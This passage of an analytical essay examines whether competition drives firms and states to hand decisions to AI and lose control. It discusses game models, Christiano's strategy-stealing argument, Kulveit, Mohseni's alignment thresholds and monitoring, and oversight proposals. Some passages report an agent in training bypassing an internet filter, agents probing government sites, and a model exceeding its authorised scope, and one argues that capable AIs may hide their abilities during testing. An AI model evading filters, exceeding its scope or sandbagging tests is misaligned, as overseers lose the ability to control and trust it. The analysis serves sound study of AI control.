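- In stratified assurance, a lasting minority goes on checking, helped by local norms about responsible use.
- In high-integrity provenance, institutions require people to disclose how they used AI and show where claims came from, and they reward or punish users accordingly.

For the value of delegating, Hila uses the formula

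U = P(n)/C + rn,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, n is the number of people who delegate, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others. Beyond some level of adoption, P falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them.

The formula can also describe companies. Let n be the share of the other companies that delegate, and let r be 0.4. Delegating takes an effort of 0.5, and its quality falls from 0.9 when nobody else delegates to 0.4 when everybody does. Suppose checking takes an effort of 1, always gives a quality of 0.9, and brings the same benefit from working as others do.

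| | The others check | The others delegate |
|---|---|---|
| This company checks | 0.9/1 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.9/1 + 0 = 0.9 |
| This company delegates | 0.9/0.5 + 0 = 1.8 | 0.4/0.5 + 0.4 = 1.2 |

Each company delegates, and all of them end up with 1.2 instead of 1.3. With these numbers, the benefit of conforming keeps them all delegating. Without it, a company that checked while the others delegated would get 0.9 and the others would get 0.8, so some companies would go back to checking. North Line would lose that benefit if, for example, ports dealt only with companies whose AIs could sign at once.

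Hila's model is not backed by data or simulation, so it cannot be used to tell which of the three outcomes is most likely. But outsiders can change one factor in the model, the time companies have to reply. If ports had to give every company a day, North Line could check a contract without losing the slot.

### Is losing control bad for business?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled AI will make too many costly mistakes to be worth using. They think companies can keep control without having a person approve every action, by limiting what an AI has access to, monitoring and auditing it, and building in ways to stop it. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, which would give firms and regulators time to learn.

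Driverless cars are a good example of a market in which taking risks to get ahead did not help companies succeed. Uber sold its driverless-car business in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Waymo had a better safety record and expanded.

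Adoption figures suggest that competition has not yet forced most firms to delegate. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites responses to a Census question in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. A firm that holds back is probably not losing much to its rivals if most of them see no benefit from AI in their profits.

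These surveys measure how many firms use AI, not how many decisions they have handed over. A few firms that delegate successfully could also be enough to pressure the rest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose research MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that people still have to review the code, test it and agree on what to release. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite this human work as a reason AI spreads slowly. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is a cost that firms will try to remove.

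Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest against the production web, in which companies run systems that nobody understands until it is too late. It is weaker against a less visible loss of control, because an AI can be reliable and profitable even when the company's board has little say in what it does. The AI that always favours full ships causes no accidents, so North Line would have a commercial reason to fix it only if the board's other wishes, such as serving the island port, also made money.

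### The pauses of 2026

AI companies are themselves principals in fierce competition, and in the late summer of 2026 two of them stopped some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

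OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, when it paused training of its top models. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

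These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that competition leaves principals unable to stop. OpenAI's managers wanted the training to stop, and it did. The August pauses do not seem to have harmed the company much, since it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Shelving the successor may harm it more. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news, although it restricted access at first.

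But the pauses were a fairly easy test. OpenAI's pauses followed serious incidents, after which continuing also carried risks, and the August pauses lasted only weeks. Both companies also still have staff who can do much of the work without agents, and stopping would be harder for a company whose agents did nearly all of it.

Anthropic had already shown some reluctance to stop alone. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even so, its pauses in August show that it was still willing to stop some work.

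In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, the only one of the three steps a company can take alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. One would expect this from companies that want to slow down together but fear falling behind if they do so alone. It doesn't prove that this is their motive, because a company gives up little by calling for coordination, and a leading company may also benefit if everyone behind it slows down.

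Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If companies can each hold back when they see a danger, they have less need for an agreement. But a company that delays its own model has effective control over its AI and very little over how fast the industry moves.

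No binding agreement on pace had followed by early October, so a company that slows down still has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The United States and China have agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

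## Would an AI loyal to each principal be enough?

Competition may push North Line's board to hand over decisions to its AI, but the board need not lose influence if that AI is loyal and as capable as South Line's. North Line's AI can do whatever South Line's AI does to get ahead. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) develops this idea into the strongest general argument that loyal AIs would keep their principals in power.

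### Copying whatever works

Suppose people hold 99% of the world's resources and AIs that serve no human hold the other 1%. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as those AIs. If every group can turn its resources into influence as effectively as the AIs can, by symmetry each group ends up with as much influence as the AIs, and people together keep 99% of all influence.

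Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. Its premise, the strategy-stealing assumption, is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a human group of similar size could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they will want.

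The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. If an unaligned AI can make money in a market, an aligned AI can do the same and give the profit to its principal. Other strategies depend on the size of the group using them. For example, an AI might prefer to work with partners who share its goals, which a majority can copy from a minority but not the other way round.

Christiano thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, but he argued that people could still keep their shares of influence. If North Line and South Line had equal resources and equally good, loyal AIs, neither should fall far behind the other.

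Keeping a share of influence does not guarantee a good outcome. In the patrol example, the two governments have equal influence and perfectly loyal AIs, yet each gets 1 instead of 100. Christiano expects groups of agents to approach efficient outcomes eventually, since otherwise some change would benefit everyone, but he acknowledges that bargaining can fail. The argument also takes the starting shares as given. Even with an AI that invests well, someone whose influence comes from her work may have little left to invest once machines do that work for less.

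Christiano thinks the assumption is only approximately true, but close enough to act on while looking for exceptions. Of the 23 readers who put a probability on that claim under his post, only four went above 50%, and the median was 28%.

### Eleven exceptions

Christiano lists eleven ways copying could fail. The last column marks the ones that depend on whether a principal can judge what an AI is doing for her or to her.

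| Exception | How copying could fail | Principal's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | People can build capable AIs but not ones that serve them | Yes |
| Changing values | Later generations want different things | No |
| Institutions | Organisations with some aims, such as short-term targets, are easier to make effective | No |
| Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with a plague that would not hurt it | No |
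| Persuasion as an attack | Someone changes what a principal wants, and her loyal AI follows | Yes |
| Unequal persuasion | Simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle values | Yes |
| Threats | A minority threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half | No |
| Recklessness | Those who do not mind a catastrophe can take bigger risks | No |
| Easier coordination | AIs with explicit goals form one coalition while people stay divided | No |
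| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist in simulations, with unclear effects | No |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on the present | No |

Christiano considers misaligned AI the most important exception. A principal who cannot tell a loyal AI from one that merely appears loyal does not know whether this exception applies to her.

Even if North Line's AI loyally does whatever the board wants, anyone who changes the board's mind also redirects the AI. The board would still pass the counterfactual test, because the outcome would depend on its wishes, but someone else would have chosen those wishes. Christiano notes that people could protect themselves by avoiding almost all uncontrolled conversation but might be unwilling to do so, and a shipping company could not stop talking to ports and customers.

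In the comments on the post, Wei Dai raised the related objection that an AI that respects its principal's wishes will also respect her mistakes, and that she may be unable to understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that she does not have to choose the strategy. She can ask the AI to make her money and ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits, and let it work out how.

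But Christiano also remarked that a user cannot tell whether she is in control. He therefore takes her wish for control to mean what she would want after careful reflection. On this view, North Line's AI could serve the board by methods that nobody at the company understands. Outcomes would follow the board's wishes, but the board would lack standby control because its members could not tell if the AI stopped serving them.

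The last exception in the table also matters for competing firms. If unaligned AIs with 1% of resources invest everything while people with 99% invest only a tenth, the AIs account for about 9% of total investment (1 / 10.9). Similarly, a company whose board keeps serving an island port at a loss will grow more slowly than a rival that reinvests every dollar. Christiano expects investing a larger share to give only a one-time advantage, which a majority might recover through taxes, but a single company cannot tax its rival.

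### Companies and states get AIs too

Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* that giving every person a loyal AI would help but would not prevent people from losing influence, because companies and states would also have loyal AIs and could spend more on computing power.

Kulveit gives the example of a person who sues a large company. The company can already afford better lawyers, but because humans do its thinking, she can sometimes outsmart it. If her cheap AI faces the company's best AI, running at great expense, Kulveit expects hers to lose.

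Kulveit thinks that giving everyone equally capable AIs would not solve the problem. A company can design its AIs to share information and follow one plan, while citizens' AIs serve people who want different things. Companies also have more to gain from AI, because they now lose information between departments and wait for busy managers to decide, whereas a person's brain already runs that person well. He bets that it would be easier to "upload Google" than to upload a person. He concludes that people would also need something like a state that aims to empower its citizens.

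The claim about computing power needs better evidence. Kulveit says the effect of unequal ability is unclear, and his research group had to cut its bargaining experiments to almost nothing for lack of funding. Project Deal supports the claim, since people with the stronger model got better prices. But Liang and Xu found that a more capable model could do worse against another vendor's model, and instructions mattered greatly in the used-car experiment. These negotiations were all short, and more computing power might matter more in a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign that lasts years.

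One reply to Kulveit proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI, adjusted to their values. These AIs would debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. The commenter agreed that without such rules, people who started out powerful and let their AIs act recklessly would gain an advantage. The proposal would equalize computing power between citizens' representatives, but it relies on the government to run the system fairly, and a government that no longer needed its citizens would have less reason to do so.

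Another reply was that citizens' AIs could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not have all the advantage. This is most convincing where people want similar things. The AIs of ten thousand tenants could quickly agree on demands to put to a landlord, but they would find it harder to agree on a national budget. A third comment was that some ways of making money require a lot of money to start, so the rich could pull ahead even if everyone's AI were equally good.

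Kulveit's post is about individuals dealing with firms and states, which are the stronger side. The argument about computing power still applies between unequal firms, or when a small country negotiates a treaty with a large one. The argument about coordination applies less, because both sides are already organised.

It is also unclear what it means for an AI to be loyal to a firm or state. An AI that serves "North Line" could serve its shareholders, its directors or the company's growth. Christiano thought institutions were much weaker than humans in the relevant sense, because companies use most of their influence to earn wages and dividends for people. If AIs did the work, companies would pay much less in wages, and people would benefit mainly as owners. Shareholders who could not enforce their claims might then gain little from owning a company, even if its AI was loyal to it.

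### How loyal would the AIs have to be?

Some people hope that humans will keep their influence even without loyal AIs, because humans and AIs will need each other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a model in which humans and an AI bargain over one unit of resources. The AI's payoff is

(1 − α) × its own goal output + α × the human payoff,

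where α is its alignment, from 0 to 1. The question is whether humans end up better off than before AI.

Humans might need only a small share of resources for this, since AI makes resources more productive. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes resources in human hands five times as productive, humans need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about humans and can't be threatened by them will give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on their cooperation. So it might leave them the 20% while that fraction is above 20%, but not once it falls below.

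Once the AI needs nothing from humans and they cannot impose costs on it, only its alignment can keep them above their old standard of living. It must then be at least

α = κx / (κx + b),

where κ is how much goal output the AI gets from each unit of resources, x is the share humans need, and b is their payoff before AI, about 0.63. With x at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The exact values depend on the units, but if κ keeps growing and x does not shrink, the minimum approaches 1. It would stay at 0.76 if humans' resources also became ten times more productive, so that they needed only 2%.

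Mohseni assumes but does not show that more capable AIs will depend less on humans, have more bargaining power, and become harder for humans to hurt, while humans become easier to hurt. Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if AIs' goals are also insatiable. The model uses no data, so it shows what would follow from these assumptions, not how likely they are.

Perfectly loyal AIs would change who is bargaining. If an AI is only a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the second party, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. North Line's directors would be safe from their AI, but the company's workers and customers might still have reason to fear the directors.

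Having several AIs does not remove the need for alignment. AIs that compete for human help bid up what humans get, but never above the value of that help, which falls to zero as AIs stop needing humans. AIs that care about humans also have a reason to leave supporting humans to other AIs. If AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep, one insufficiently aligned AI can eventually reduce the human share to the pre-AI standard or below.

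This conclusion differs from Christiano's because the two arguments assume different behaviour. Mohseni's aligned AIs give resources to humans now and so grow more slowly. Christiano's loyal AIs can reinvest those resources for their principals and hand over the benefits later, although people cannot reinvest everything because they need to eat in the meantime.

Mohseni also argues that, to stop misaligned AIs from spreading, monitoring must impose an expected penalty at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to humans. Suppose that share is 20%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 60% of the resources of each one caught. The expected penalty is 30%, which is enough. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, they catch fewer as misalignment spreads, and with these numbers misaligned AIs take over once they make up more than a third. Mohseni therefore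 recommends monitors from outside the population. Two shipping lines could apply this by having people or another developer's AI audit their agents.

Finally, humans may value control itself as well as what they consume. Let c be the weight they put on control, ρ the chance that they would use it to correct the AI, and g the value of the AI's goal, from 0 to 1. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power then leaves humans better off than before only if

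α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c).

This assumes that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. If c is 0.5 and g is 1, the AI needs an alignment of 0.17 when ρ is 0.1, and 0.5 when ρ is 0.5. The AI must care more about humans to accept oversight that they are more likely to use. If ρ is zero, an AI that cares nothing for humans loses nothing by leaving them in nominal control. The formula therefore gives a reason why nominal control could outlast effective control.

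### Are several powers still safer than one?

Even if some principals lose control, a world with several of them may be safer than one where a single organisation controls advanced AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people neglect the dangers of such concentrated control. The organisation could impose its values permanently, attract ruthless people who want to run it, and present a single target for attackers. It would probably also have fewer people working to catch a deceptive AI than many separate organisations would. Rivals who feared it would take over might attack it first.

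The essay concedes that a multipolar world has its own dangers, including wider access to biological and cyber weapons, repeated attempts to seize power, and competition that leaves everyone worse off. It argues only that multipolar arrangements deserve more attention, not that they are certainly better.

These benefits do not require every principal to control its AI. If South Line's board lost control of its AI, North Line or the port might notice and refuse to deal with it. A single world authority would have no outsider to check it. But this safeguard is much weaker if every AI runs on the same model, or if competition has made all the boards equally dependent on their AIs, because several organisations could then fail in the same way at once.

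### Requiring people to take part

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters such as elections, military operations and critical infrastructure. The minimum is meant to stop AIs from replacing or outvoting people.

Requiring a human's agreement may give people only a veto. Suppose North Line's pricing committee has two humans and three AIs and decides by majority. If the company adds a rule that at least one human must agree, the three AIs can no longer decide alone, and the two humans can block any price by voting against it together. But the humans still cannot set a price without an AI's vote. As with the patrol treaty, a veto may leave people choosing between a poor proposal and nothing. A stronger rule would let the humans decide without any AI.

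Any such rule slows decisions to the pace of the people involved. The National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* proposes limiting this delay in military command by making human checkpoints mandatory only at set levels of escalation and keeping logs that others can audit. AIs could then act quickly on routine matters.

A rival might still gain by dropping the checkpoints. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes Alex Wang of Scale AI, who claimed that forces with AI agents "at the helm" could win before less advanced enemies responded. His company supplied data to AI developers, so he had an interest in the claim. But if he is right, states would be most tempted to drop human checkpoints where mistakes would be worst. Each state might hesitate because removing its own checkpoints also makes an accidental war more likely.

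### Keeping the ability to take over

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. To pass, an organisation would have to maintain human expertise, knowledge of how the organisation works, and procedures for people to deliberate. The test addresses the loss of standby control when a company stops training people.

These tests need not slow everyday decisions, but they cost money. North Line would have to keep freight analysts and give them enough real work to stay competent. South Line could save the wages by not employing analysts. It would do better than North Line in every year that its AI worked, but much worse if the AI failed. A board under pressure from investors might accept that risk.

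The analysts might also become hard to hire. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a model in which AI agents give people less reason to learn. In the model, individual learning also sustains shared knowledge, so very accurate agents can do more harm than good, and there can be a tipping point. If the model is right, one company's training programme may not be enough, and its rivals would benefit from it without paying.

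Boudreaux told RAND that his team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. An audit could identify a loss of expertise before a company needed that expertise, but it would not make the company pay to restore it.

### Changing which agents principals choose

Principals can also get worse results because each chooses an agent to suit itself. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) proposes that a mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, influence this choice before the agents start to bargain.

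In one example, two parties each choose between a strong, costly model and a cheap one. The second party can also use a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. Without intervention, both choose cheap models and the second party uses the tool.

| | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models with the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Cheap models without the tool | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
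| Strong models without the tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Both parties would prefer strong models without the tool to what they choose. Banning the tool would not produce that outcome, because each would still prefer a cheap model, but it would raise the total. The second party would lose 0.05 under the ban, so it would agree to it only if the first party paid it at least that much.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied the idea to data from bargaining between 13 models, all now old. They calculated that limiting both sides to most of Google's Gemini models would raise the combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving vouchers to parties that followed the recommendation, would raise it by about 30%. But if the platform also allowed one outdated Gemini model, the parties could settle on a worse outcome than they would with no restriction.

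Mediation slows bargaining little, since the parties choose their agents beforehand. A company could gain by secretly using a banned tool, so the mediator must be able to control access to tools and models. The calculations also include only the bargainers' payoffs. If both governments in the patrol example were limited to one vendor's models, they might reach agreements faster, but those agreements might all share an unwanted bias towards wide strips. Whoever runs the platform would then have considerable power over both governments.

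### Sending disputes back to principals

MPAC, the technical standard that Qian and colleagues propose, addresses the danger that agents will settle a conflict before their principals know about it. Under its stricter rules, an agent must announce its plans before acting. A coordinating program checks for overlapping plans and reports them. If nobody resolves a conflict in time, the program blocks further changes to whatever is in dispute. The standard also requires a way to escalate designated kinds of conflict to a human.

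A system that alerts principals only when their agents disagree could alert both boards if the two shipping lines' agents wanted the same slot. It would not help with the 7.5-mile treaty, because the agents there agree. Such a system can miss a deal that suits both agents but neither principal.

In a test that Qian and colleagues ran only once, three agents reviewed related parts of a computer program. They took 132 seconds when they worked one after another with human mediation and 27 seconds with MPAC. Nearly all the saving came from less waiting, so each dispute sent to a person reduces it. In their demonstration of escalation, the arbiter was another AI, which avoided this delay but left people out of the decision.

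A company might gain by leaving the system and acting without notice, unless the port refused to deal with agents outside the system. It might also gain by staying in and abusing the rules. For example, if North Line already held the disputed slot, it could keep the slot by prolonging the conflict while changes were blocked. A default decision after a deadline would prevent this, but whoever chose the default would have power over both companies.

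### Keeping AI as an adviser

A board can address the gradual transfer of final decisions to AI by keeping some decisions for itself and using AI only for advice on them. This may slow the board down, but a rival would gain little from the delay if the board kept only decisions that take weeks anyway, such as buying a ship. Groups in *Choose Your Agent* earned somewhat more with an AI delegate than with an AI adviser, though the evidence for this was weak.

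An adviser can still shape the options. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Directors could likewise write down the terms they want from a port contract before they consult an AI. This would take a few minutes, so a rival would gain almost nothing by skipping it, and it would leave a record that the directors could later compare with what they signed.

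### Limiting delegation together

When delegation pays only because rivals do it too, principals can agree to limit it. Suppose the profits in the earlier example of strategic delegation are monthly and South Line needs a month to respond. If North Line openly broke an agreement not to delegate, it would gain 12.5 once and then lose 28 every month. If it broke the agreement secretly, it would lose money from the start, because South Line would not cut back. Two companies that expect to compete for years could therefore keep such an agreement without a court to enforce it.

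An agreement is much harder to keep if AI is faster or cheaper, because a company can then gain from using it secretly. Sometimes a third party can remove the advantage. A port could do this by giving every company a day to reply, without having to find out who used an AI. Two navies have no third party to set such a rule, and either government could hide software more easily than ships. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests partly open-source AI assistants that others could test before relying on their commitments. This would help only if each side could verify that the other was using the assistant it had tested.

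Joint limits can also hurt people outside the agreement. The shipping lines' agreement would raise freight rates for their customers, and a competition authority might well treat it as a cartel. An agreement between two governments to keep people in charge of their weapons does not raise the same concern, because the public in both countries benefits if it prevents an accidental war.

Mohseni's results imply that if such an agreement limits only AIs above some level of capability, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities during testing, even if it is aligned. A limit on particular decisions, such as firing at a ship, avoids this problem. Mohseni also recommends binding AIs to future terms while people can still halt the move to more capable, independent AIs. Principals with loyal AIs have a similar reason to agree early, because a board or ministry can credibly offer to limit its AI's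 use while it can still manage without that AI.
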